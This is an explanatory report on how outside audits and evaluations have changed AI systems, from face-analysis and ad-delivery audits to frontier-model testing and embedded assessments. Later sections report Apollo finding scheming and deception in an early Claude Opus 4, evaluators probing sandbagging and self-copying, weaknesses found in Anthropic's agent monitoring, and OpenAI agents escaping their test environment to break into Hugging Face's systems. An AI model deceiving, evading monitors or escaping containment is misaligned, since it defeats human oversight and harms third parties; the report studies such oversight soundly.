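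Because both sets of documents are public, a researcher could make that count by listing every recommendation, classifying the platform's response, and checking the next year's audit for signs that the platform did what it promised. If platforms accepted 95% of recommendations, the auditors might have great influence, or they might have recommended only what their clients were happy to do. The researcher would also need to separate recommendations about paperwork from those about the system itself, because otherwise a promise to keep better records would count the same as a promise to change what millions of people see.

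## Systems measured before and after an outside review

New York's published audits rarely show whether a hiring tool improved from one year to the next. Better records exist for a few other AI systems because researchers, monitors or journalists followed them through an outside review. A court backed one of the reviewers, while others could only publish their results and hope the company responded.

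### Face analysis after a public audit

In May 2017, the Gender Shades study tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) that classifies the person in a photograph as male or female. No company commissioned the audit, and the researchers could not force the companies to respond. They used photographs of members of parliament, 44.6% of them women and 46.4% with darker skin, a more even mix than in most test sets of the time. All three products had their highest error rate on darker-skinned women.

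The researchers sent their results to the companies on 19 December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, the following February. IBM released a new version 66 days after the notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested all three again on the same photographs:

| Product | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between worst and best group, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
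|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |

"Actionable Auditing" also tested two products that "Gender Shades" had not covered. Amazon's had an error rate of 8.66% overall and 31.37% on darker-skinned women, and Kairos's had 6.60% overall and 22.50% on darker-skinned women.

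This comparison falls short of a controlled experiment. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as much as the companies in the first audit, but from a worse starting point. The researchers also did not choose the companies at random. They picked the original three partly for their market share, then added Amazon because police used its product and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with Gender Shades. If Kairos had already started fixing its product in response to that study, the comparison would understate the audit's effect.

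The pattern of improvement also doesn't clearly show that the companies were responding to the audit. Accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women and least for lighter-skinned men, as we'd expect from a response to the audit. But the products already made very few mistakes on lighter-skinned men, so any general improvement would also have shown up mainly in the other groups.

The audit probably caused much of the change. Three competitors cut their gaps by more than half within eight months of getting the results. IBM released its new version the day before the study was presented at a conference, and the lead author presented IBM's updated figures along with her own. The companies didn't have the test photographs, so they could not have tuned their products to them.

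What happened to Amazon next strengthens the case. After the 2019 paper publicised its results, Amazon released an updated product too. *Saving Face* (2020) then tested several companies on a different set of photographs. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.50 percentage points for Amazon and 0.25 for Microsoft, but 19.10 for Clarifai, which the earlier audits had not named. General progress in the field doesn't easily explain why Clarifai was still so far behind. (The new photographs may have been easier, so Amazon's figure isn't directly comparable with its 2018 result.)

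The same study found large disparities in Amazon's and Microsoft's products on tasks other than classifying gender. The companies apparently fixed mainly the problems that the auditors had measured and published. Other companies built these products into their own software, so an improvement reached the public only when those companies switched to the new version.

### Meta's housing ads

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had much less choice about whether to respond. In June 2022 the US government sued it, alleging that the algorithms that decide who sees housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. A court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, then the legal maximum, and agreed to build a system to even out who sees housing ads, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. It also accepted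 numerical targets and court oversight until 27 June 2026. Meta proposed and pays the outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, but the Justice Department had to consent to the choice.

The targets use a measure that the settlement calls variance, which has nothing to do with variance in statistics. It compares the people who saw an ad with the people who were eligible to see it because they matched the advertiser's criteria. Both sides of the comparison count impressions, meaning the number of times an ad appears on someone's screen. Suppose the women eligible for an ad get 50% of all ad impressions in the eligible audience, but 62% of the impressions for this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the differences for each group:

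½ × (|0.50 − 0.62| + |0.50 − 0.38|) = 0.12

12% of the ad's impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. The calculation for race uses four groups (Black, Hispanic, white and other), and Meta estimates people's race from their surname and postal code.

Meta reduces variance by adjusting bids. A housing ad competes with other ads in an automatic auction whenever it could appear on someone's screen. The new system raises the ad's bid if the person probably belongs to a group that has seen too little of the ad, and can lower it if the group has seen too much. It uses a numerical summary of the person's behaviour on the platform and the latest measurement of the ad's variance, without data on the person's own sex or race.

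The settlement sets a minimum share of housing ads that must stay within each variance limit. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) covers January to April 2023, and Guidehouse's 2024 report of the same name covers May to August 2024, by which time the targets had risen. These are the results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

| Variance limit | Target, early 2023 | Result | Target, mid-2024 | Result |
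|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% or less | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% or less | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods, including the separate targets for ads with at least 300 impressions. Guidehouse recalculated Meta's figures from totals that Meta had supplied, so their exact match offers only limited reassurance. When Guidehouse tested the calculations on made-up data, the random noise that Meta adds to protect privacy made ads look more skewed on average, so the noise probably didn't make Meta's results look better than they were.

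Both periods came after the system's launch, so the table can't show how skewed the ads were without it. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports a two-week randomised test in which Meta's engineers had compared ads with and without the system. The share of housing ads with a variance above 10% was 76% lower with the system for sex and 54% lower for race. If 20% of ads in the control group were over the limit for sex, the system would have reduced that to about 5%. A weaker version that could only raise bids reduced the share by 54% for sex and 30% for race.

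### An independent test of Meta's fix

The company had an obvious interest in these results, but an independent test also found a large effect. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, bought ads as ordinary customers. They ran two copies of each ad for a day, with a budget of $20 per copy, and declared one copy to be a housing ad, which turns the system on. The ads were actually for things such as golf, a hair product and university courses, because Meta can reject a real housing ad that the advertiser doesn't declare. Six ads, three audiences, and separate tests for sex and race gave them 36 pairs.

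Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system, so there was less to reduce.

These figures may be somewhat too favourable. The researchers couldn't see the eligible audience that Meta uses as its baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of all the ads that had the system on. Those ads would be fairly close to their own average even if the system were using the wrong target. But the audiences did change a lot. The hair product ad's audience, for instance, went from 60–65% Black to 43–44% Black.

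With the system on, ads also reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. In four of the six pairs for the hair product ad, both of the groups compared saw less of it. This is called levelling down, where the gap closes because the better-off group loses and nobody gains. If the same happens with real housing ads, some of the progress in Guidehouse's reports consists of fewer people seeing those ads.

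The exact size of the cost is uncertain because the researchers showed each copy to a different audience, to keep the copies from bidding against each other, and competition from other advertisers may have differed between those audiences. The ads were also tiny, and all the audiences came from North Carolina's voter records.

The lower reach seems avoidable, though. Imana and colleagues split the same $20 equally among four separate campaigns, aimed at Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of tests, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Few advertisers could do this themselves, because they don't know the race of their audience, but Meta could do it for them using the estimates it already makes.

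Guidehouse would not have noticed the problem, because it receives no data on costs and the targets don't cover how many people an ad reaches. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. The targets also give an ad with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that a company could exempt the largest 19% of its ads, meet the 81% target for race, and leave 79% of all impressions uncorrected. They don't claim that Meta has done this.

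Meta chose to extend the system to job and credit ads, for which it had no legal targets. When the researchers declared the hair product ad as one of these, its audience was 55–60% Black, much closer to the result with no correction than to the result for housing. The evidence is thin because they tested only one ad on three audiences, but it compares the same company using the same technology with and without a legal obligation, and the obligation appears to have made a large difference. The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court oversight would last until June 2026. After that, Meta would have no settlement targets for housing either.

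### Upstart and the search for a fairer model

Upstart, a US lending company, uses an AI model to help decide who gets a loan. In December 2020 it agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to hire the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). The firm was to test whether the model put any protected group at a disadvantage and, if so, whether a less discriminatory model could predict repayment comparably well.

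That second test comes from US discrimination law. A lender may use a model that approves one group less often if the model serves a legitimate business need, such as avoiding bad loans. But if a less discriminatory model would reasonably meet the same need, the lender has to adopt it.

Such models can exist because different combinations of variables often contain similar information about whether someone will repay, so two models may be about equally accurate overall but approve different people. To find a better one, a team trains many versions. It might remove or alter variables, change the training settings, or penalise gaps between groups during training. It then tests every version on borrowers who were not in the training data and keeps those that narrow the gap without losing much accuracy.

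Suppose a lender has 8,000 white and 2,000 Black applicants, and its search finds this alternative:

| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio of approval rates | Defaults among 5,600 loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 4,800 (60%) | 800 (40%) | 0.67 | 280 (5.0%) |
| Alternative | 4,700 (58.8%) | 900 (45%) | 0.77 | 291 (5.2%) |

Each model approves 5,600 people, but the alternative approves 100 more Black applicants and leads to 11 more defaults. Whether the lender has to adopt it depends on whether 11 more defaults counts as comparable performance.

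Relman Colfax, the monitor, reported in November 2021 that Upstart's model approved Black applicants significantly less often than non-Hispanic white applicants. The comparison didn't adjust for creditworthiness, so it didn't prove illegal discrimination, but it was enough to start a search for alternative models. By September 2022 the monitor had identified one that would probably have been viable, but Upstart had since updated its model, so the alternative was to a version no longer in use. Relman Colfax's summary of the case says it recommended that Upstart run the same search on its new model and on future updates.

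The two sides never agreed on how much accuracy Upstart could be expected to give up. Relman Colfax wanted to allow for the uncertainty in how any model will perform. In the example above, chance alone could easily produce anywhere from 248 to 312 defaults among 5,600 loans with a true default rate of 5%. A lender that made one such batch of loans with each model couldn't tell which was more accurate. Very few alternatives would match the existing model exactly, and the monitor's final report, quoted in American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*, called it a "critical" issue whether they have to.

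Upstart replied that the monitor's alternative would make its models unacceptably less accurate. The objection is worth taking seriously, because a difference that is undetectable in a small sample can still be real. If the lender in the example made 560,000 loans, an increase in defaults from 5.0% to 5.2% would mean 1,120 more defaults, far too many to attribute to chance. A statistical range can show whether a loss of accuracy is detectable, but someone still has to decide how large a loss is reasonable. The sides could have agreed on a figure before the search started, as Meta and the Justice Department did with their variance targets, although any figure would have been somewhat arbitrary.

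In March 2024 the three parties announced an impasse. According to Upstart's copy of the joint statement, Upstart had proposed an alternative that it claimed could substantially reduce the gap in approvals, but the monitor did not validate the claim. The monitor could evidently recommend a model but not impose one.

The review did have some effect. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) reports that Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's recommendations and improved its fair-lending programme. The monitor found no gap in pricing and no evidence that the model used variables as close stand-ins for race. But it found a gap in approvals for Black applicants, and Upstart refused the recommendation aimed most directly at closing it. Better testing procedures could still lead to a fairer model later.

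### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam developed and ran its own system, Smart Check, so it didn't need to persuade a company to act. Smart Check flagged welfare applications that might need further investigation. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, it used 15 pieces of information about each application, and an employee then checked the ones it flagged.

Amsterdam had tried hard to build a responsible system, and it revised the model when tests revealed bias. In a pilot on real applications, the city found that some biases remained, including one against women, and scrapped the system. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) summarises the investigation that made this public. The Digital Speaker's blog post *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* adds that the city had reweighted the training data, and that the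 model first treated migrants and men unfairly, and later Dutch nationals and women. That account is second-hand, but such a reversal is plausible because reweighting balances only the old data.

The old data may also have been misleading. A model like this learns from past investigations, and nobody knows what officials would have found in the applications they never investigated. If officials scrutinized migrants more closely, the records would contain more problems among migrants even if migrants made mistakes no more often than others. Correcting for that involves guesswork, which can only be checked against new cases.

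Of the reviews in this section, Amsterdam's led to the most complete change, since the city stopped using the model altogether. The city consulted people outside the project, but they played only a limited part, and the decisive finding came from the city's own pilot. Rainforest Journalism Fund describes a deep disagreement between people who saw the project as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system and people who thought no technical adjustment could remove the risk to recipients' rights. The pilot didn't settle that disagreement, but its results gave both sides a reason to stop the project.

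It is harder to say whether applicants are better off when employees choose which applications to investigate. A full evaluation would compare how often each group faced a needless investigation with and without the model.

### HireVue's commissioned audit

HireVue sells software for video interviews and candidate assessments. It is the vendor behind several of the New York audits that looked nearly identical. After critics accused its algorithms of bias, HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm founded by mathematician Cathy O'Neil. In a press release, HireVue (2021) quoted the audit's conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

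The audit had a narrower scope than that sentence suggests. ORCAA (2021) states that it covered HireVue's pre-built assessments for early-career and campus hires. An employer that used a custom assessment to hire experienced managers would have learned little from it. Engler (2021), writing in Fast Company, argued that HireVue seemed more interested in good press than in real scrutiny. Ryan Carrier runs ForHumanity, an organisation that offers a course for AI auditors. He told HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that, without common standards, reports like HireVue's were "a consulting gig" rather than audits. (Carrier's organisation stands to gain if the market adopts formal standards, though that doesn't make him wrong.)

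The auditors may have done good work within their scope. In Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021), HireVue's Lindsey Zuloaga said she was struck by how widely the auditors had sought out the different kinds of people affected by the algorithms. ORCAA's report describes steps HireVue was taking in response to the findings. But HireVue had chosen the auditor and could ignore its advice.

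HireVue did stop analysing candidates' faces at about this time, which was a substantial change. As with the redesign of Epic's sepsis model, the timing doesn't establish that the outside review was the cause. Critics had been publicly attacking facial analysis, and HireVue might have dropped it under that pressure without an audit. The change also affected fewer people than HireVue's size would suggest, because only about 20% of its customers were using the software's predictions, while the rest had people review the videos.

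Removing the facial analysis changed what the system took into account, but may not have changed how fairly it scored people. A model that relies on what candidates say can still give some groups lower scores, for example if it handles certain accents badly. Testing this would require comparing selection rates for the same candidates with and without facial analysis. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) used the case to examine whether audits make algorithms less biased or are just good publicity, but the HireVue audit doesn't provide the evidence to decide.

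### Singapore's assurance pilot

All these reviews concerned models that sort or score people. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot is one of the few organised attempts to bring outside testers into companies that use generative AI. A Singapore government agency and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched it in February 2025. The pilot matched 17 organisations that had built generative AI into their products or operations with 16 specialist testing firms, in Singapore and eight other places.

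The rules described in the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* make its tests unusually relevant to deployed systems. Each application had to be live or on its way to going live. The testers had to be independent of the organisation that built or ran it, and they had to test the application itself, not just the language model inside it or the paperwork around it. Testing the application matters because it can fail even when the model works well, for instance if a hospital's software feeds the model the wrong patient's records. The acceptable error rate also depends on the use, and is much lower for medical advice than for an internal helpdesk.

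The organisers' main findings are about how to test. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports their conclusion that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. The headline results include no named deployer that repaired, delayed or withdrew an application because of what a tester found. Some of the 17 may well have done so, since a deployer that lets a specialist test its product would probably not ignore a serious fault. But counting repairs was not one of the pilot's three stated aims, which were to develop testing norms, lay the foundations for an assurance market and guide the makers of testing tools.

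The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the follow-up work as draft voluntary guidelines on four risks (invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks and deliberate attacks), improvements to its free testing toolkit, and another group of participants. A permanent successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025. Its aims include making testing easier and growing the market for testing, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly*. As of late 2026, there appears to be no public count of the changes either programme has led to.

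The organisers could collect that information without much difficulty by asking every deployer what the testers found, what changed as a result, and whether the same test gave a better result afterwards. They could publish the totals without naming anyone. The results would probably be better than in the market at large because the deployers volunteered, but they would still be more useful than a list of participants.

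### What the successes share

The clearest improvements were in face analysis and Meta's housing ads. In both cases the reviewers used a numerical measure they could apply again later, and outsiders could test the system without the company's permission. The companies also controlled their own models, unlike the New York employers who depend on a vendor. They had strong reasons to act on the results, since the face-analysis companies faced bad publicity and competition and Meta was under a court order.

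Upstart had some of these features too. It controlled its model, and the monitor measured the gap and published its reports. But the parties had no agreed limit on the loss of accuracy, and the monitor couldn't force a decision. HireVue commissioned its own audit and faced no court order, though it faced a lot of bad publicity. The face-analysis companies showed that legal force isn't always necessary, but some outside pressure probably is when a fix has serious drawbacks for the company. Correcting the errors also made Microsoft's product better for its customers, whereas Upstart expected to lose accuracy.

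There are too few cases to be confident about any of this. With half a dozen reviews that differ in many ways, it's easy to find a feature the successful ones share, even if it had nothing to do with their success.

The cases are also far from a random sample, since researchers and journalists write about reviews that are interesting. Suppose 20 out of 200 outside reviews led to a measurable change. If half of those 20 and 5% of the other 180 got a detailed write-up, readers would see ten successes and nine failures. They might conclude that outside reviews work about half the time, when the true figure is 10%.

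The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Amsterdam's failure was more newsworthy than a model passing its pilot and entering service would have been. A company that fixes a fault after a confidential review has little reason to disclose the fault. And the systems with before-and-after figures are mostly ones that anyone can test by sending in photographs or buying ads, while outsiders can't test a bank's credit model or an employer's hiring screen unless its owner cooperates.

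Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering trials before they know the results. A public register of AI reviews could work the same way. At the start of a review, the reviewer would record the system, the measure and the planned retest date, so that a review that changed nothing would be as visible as one that led to a change.

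## Developers' responses to outside findings about frontier models

Nobody keeps a public register of outside reviews of frontier models, but evaluators have published enough findings for researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center to count how often developers responded. The usefulness of that count depends on the developers, who usually decide what evaluators may see and often have a say in what they publish.

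### From access to publication

Four of the best-known evaluators are METR, a non-profit; Apollo Research; and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), METR tests whether a model could automate AI research, copy itself without permission or commit sabotage, while Apollo looks for covert and deceptive actions. Both government bodies test models for skills relevant to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical misuse, and also test the safeguards against such misuse.

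Outside evaluators need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, of which 12 came from partnerships with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR tested without the companies' involvement.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company usually works with outside evaluators. They sign a non-disclosure agreement and get secure access to early versions of the model. Those who study cyber or biological risks have tested it with its safeguards on, which shows what an ordinary user could get out of it, and with them off, which shows what it could do for someone who had defeated them. Some evaluators also read the model's written reasoning, which may reveal that it is deliberately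 underperforming.

The evaluator then chooses its tests. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in the institute's first year, describes four main kinds. Automated question sets are quick and broad. Agent tests give the model software tools and a task with several steps. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model or defeat its safeguards. Human uplift studies compare people using the model with people using only existing tools, such as internet search.

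The institute planned to test models in three tiers, where worrying results in one tier would lead to slower and more careful tests in the next. The automated tier takes one to two weeks including the report, the standard tier another one to two weeks, and the most intensive tier several weeks. If an evaluator gets a model three weeks before launch and the automated tests find something alarming after ten days, there may be just enough time for the standard tests, but the model will be on sale before a full red-teaming exercise has finished.

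Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access to the model and to information. A test that finds nothing may therefore mean only that the evaluators ran out of time or didn't find the right prompts. UK AISI thought the science was too new for an evaluation to certify a system as safe.

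OpenAI reviews evaluators' publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and the contract excerpts it has released require its written approval to publish. Under those excerpts, the output of unreleased models is confidential, as is anything the evaluator discovers by using those models. OpenAI offers evaluators payment that does not depend on the result, though METR accepts none.

Results mostly reach the public through system cards, which developers publish alongside new models. As Brundage and colleagues note, these cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about methods, and some analyses suggest that reporting quality has declined. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) concludes that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, what becomes public and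 how people interpret the results.

### The Belfer Center's count

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler examined what happens after evaluations are published. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

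Many findings need no response. A report that a model is bad at planning laboratory work, for instance, gives its developer nothing to fix. The researchers therefore narrowed the list to adverse findings that came from actual tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and revealed a credible safety hazard according to the safety frameworks that frontier developers publish. Using the companies' own standards makes it harder for them to dismiss the list as outsiders' personal concerns.

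| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a qualifying company response | 25 (14%) |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 (86%) |

The researchers set the criteria for significant risk in advance, so they couldn't adjust them afterwards to get a more striking percentage. The result also depends heavily on what they counted as a response. The company had to adopt a specific mitigation that was proportionate to the problem, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction. It also had to document the mitigation publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding.

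Suppose an evaluator publishes a way to get past a model's filter for dangerous requests. The definition would sort the company's possible reactions like this:

| What the company does | Qualifying response? |
|---|---|
| Installs a better filter and publishes a note that credits the evaluator's finding | Yes |
| Installs the same filter and describes it in a release note without mentioning the finding | No |
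| Installs the same filter and publishes nothing | No |
| Thanks the evaluator and promises to keep improving its safeguards | No |
| Does nothing | No |

Users get the same protection in the first three rows, but only the first would count as a qualifying response. The 154 findings without one could therefore have met with a mixture of neglect, vague promises, inadequate fixes and good fixes that nobody publicised or credited.

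Deciding whether a response is specific and proportionate also takes judgement, and other coders might have been more generous. But even if the researchers were wrong about one in five of the 154, the share with a response would rise only to about 31%. Coding errors alone are therefore unlikely to change the result that most of these findings have no clear public answer.

Policymakers responded to the findings slightly more often than companies did. The researchers documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one of those cases involved binding action. A developer that ignored a published finding therefore had little reason to fear that a government would force it to respond.

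The Belfer study recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, based on a comparison with the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Casper also co-wrote the paper by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues on giving evaluators more access, so he had a view on oversight before the count began. His earlier view doesn't cast doubt on the figures, but it is a reason to consider them separately from the recommendations.

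### What 86% can and cannot establish

The study found limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. A headline such as "AI companies ignore 86% of safety warnings" would overstate this result.

Companies may have fixed far more than 14% of the findings. If every qualifying response was a real fix, the observed 14% is the share of findings that companies fixed multiplied by the share of those fixes that they documented and credited to outsiders. If companies documented and credited every fix, they fixed 14% of the problems. If they did so for half of their fixes, they fixed 28%, and if they did so for a quarter, they fixed 56%. If they did so for only one in seven, they fixed nearly all of the problems. We can't tell from the count which of these is closest to the truth.

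Developers have ordinary reasons to keep a fix quiet. Describing a new safeguard can help attackers look for the next weakness. Lawyers may not want the company to admit that the old safeguard was inadequate. Engineers may also have been working on the problem already, so crediting the evaluator would be inaccurate. But companies like to be seen acting responsibly, and adding a sentence to a system card takes little effort. It is hard to believe that developers fixed nearly all of the 179 problems and didn't mention most of the fixes.

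Requiring attribution avoids crediting evaluators with improvements that would have happened anyway, but it also misses some real influence. The requirement would exclude a case like Epic's redesigned sepsis model, which nobody can firmly link to outside criticism.

Some findings also have no obvious fix. A developer can change a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't retrieve copies of weights that people have downloaded. Other developers may deal with a fault in the next model and leave the old one unchanged until they retire it. Findings from August 2026 were less than four months old when the study appeared, which is a short time to retrain a model, test it and publish an account.

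The sample also includes only published findings, so it omits any problem that an evaluator reported privately and the company fixed before launch. This omission probably makes developers look worse than they are. Companies may be most willing to fix these problems, because they invited the evaluator and have not yet released the product. But confidentiality could equally hide findings that a company rejected, and readers of a system card with one sentence about outside testing can't tell which happened.

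The 14% could also be too high as a measure of behaviour change, because a documented mitigation may not work, or may work only against the exact prompts in the evaluator's report. If a fifth of the 25 mitigations failed when someone repeated the original test, 20 of the 179 findings, or about 11%, would have led to a documented fix that worked.

### Fixes that companies have described

Several public cases show that outside testing can change a frontier system. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described changes they had made after tests by CAISI and UK AISI. OpenAI said it took no more than one business day to fix security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, and that UK AISI's reports had led it to improve its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said a discovery by the institutes had led it to restructure part of its safeguards instead of just patching the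 fault.

These accounts have the features the Belfer researchers looked for: a specific change, a named evaluator and a public statement by the company. They also show how fast a developer can act when it controls the system and agrees there is a fault.

However, the companies chose which cases to publicize. A developer that received 20 findings and fixed only the easiest five could publish an equally encouraging account. Closing a security hole also costs a company very little compared with delaying a launch or withdrawing a popular feature, so a quick fix is weak evidence of how the company would respond to a finding that threatened a product.

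According to the system card Anthropic published in May 2025, Apollo Research found so much scheming and deception in an early version of Claude Opus 4 that it advised against releasing it, even for use inside Anthropic. Anthropic released a later version and said it had dealt with the training problem behind much of the behaviour.

It isn't clear how much effect Apollo's advice had. Developers routinely replace early versions before launch, so Anthropic might never have intended to release the one Apollo tested. Still, Anthropic published the advice even though it was embarrassing, which allowed readers to ask whether the final version was better. If the company had left the advice out, readers would not have known about the same fix.

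Outside reviewers can also change how a developer tests its own models. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss model, OpenAI retrained the model to be dangerous so that it could estimate the worst a malicious user could do with it. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise the method. They studied the results over several weeks and made recommendations, and OpenAI changed its final procedure. It published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

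That record is unusually useful because it includes refusals as well as successes. But the change was to a test, and a better test affects what users experience only if its result leads the company to alter the model or its release plans. Even if neither happened, the review could have been valuable because it would have given OpenAI firmer grounds for releasing the model as it was.

### Evaluators inside the companies

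Testing a model from outside can't reveal much about how its developer uses it internally. AI companies now have their own models write code and run experiments, often with access to sensitive systems. Whether that is safe depends partly on the permissions the company gives the models, its monitoring software and the staff who respond to alerts.

In an embedded assessment, evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares this with on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and food production. It also argues that embedded assessment can be more secure than remote access, because the most sensitive material never has to leave the building.

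METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. Three more arrangements followed by late October:

| 2026 | Company | Evaluators | Time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic | One from METR | Three weeks | Part of its agent monitoring |
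| July–August | OpenAI | Two from METR, one from Redwood Research | Six days | Agents' behaviour in a hacking incident |
| October (published) | OpenAI | One from METR, one from Redwood Research | Three weeks | Internal misalignment monitoring |
| From October | Anthropic | Six from METR | Ongoing | Risk assessment |

According to METR, the three-week exercises at both companies found previously unknown weaknesses in their monitoring systems. 4o4-ai's summary of the Anthropic exercise, *Red teaming Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems*, adds that Anthropic had since patched some of its weaknesses and that METR did not think any of them severely undermined the company's main safety claims.

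This is remediation after an outside finding, and it probably happened because the evaluator could examine systems that customers never see. Under the Belfer definition, however, a patch that only the evaluator mentions wouldn't count, because the company itself has to document it. "Some" is also too vague to tell readers how many weaknesses remain, or whether Anthropic left them because they were minor, difficult to fix or already covered by another safeguard.

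The summer investigation at OpenAI followed a more serious event, in which agents running on an internal OpenAI model escaped their restricted test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July. They were due to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice to examine more data and run more experiments, according to a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

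Even with six days, the limits were considerable. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't put questions to the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to delegate a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI also set the scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) contrasts the outside analysis with the company's own report, which also covered what happened before the attack and in the days after it. (Fortune gives an even narrower period for the outside work, 7 to 13 July.)

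The investigators produced 91 pages and stated that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the assessment "informed its own analysis". That statement acknowledges some influence but names no particular change, so readers can't tell from it which new safeguards exist because of the outside investigators and which OpenAI would have introduced anyway.

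After the incident, the heads of both companies promised more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. Sam Altman of OpenAI then committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed only general support.

Anthropic began to carry out its promise on 15 October, when it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as its own risk-assessment team, with company hardware and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

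Six people with continuing access can check whether a patch still works after the next software update, which one person with three weeks cannot do. They can also follow up an odd result without negotiating a new contract. But access does not oblige the company to act on what they find, and Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight. The arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic could presumably narrow or end it. Evaluators who share an office with the company's staff for a year may also adopt the staff's assumptions, although evaluators who stay outside may misunderstand how the systems work.

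Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. A senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. The company would also publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and how, and later report its progress.

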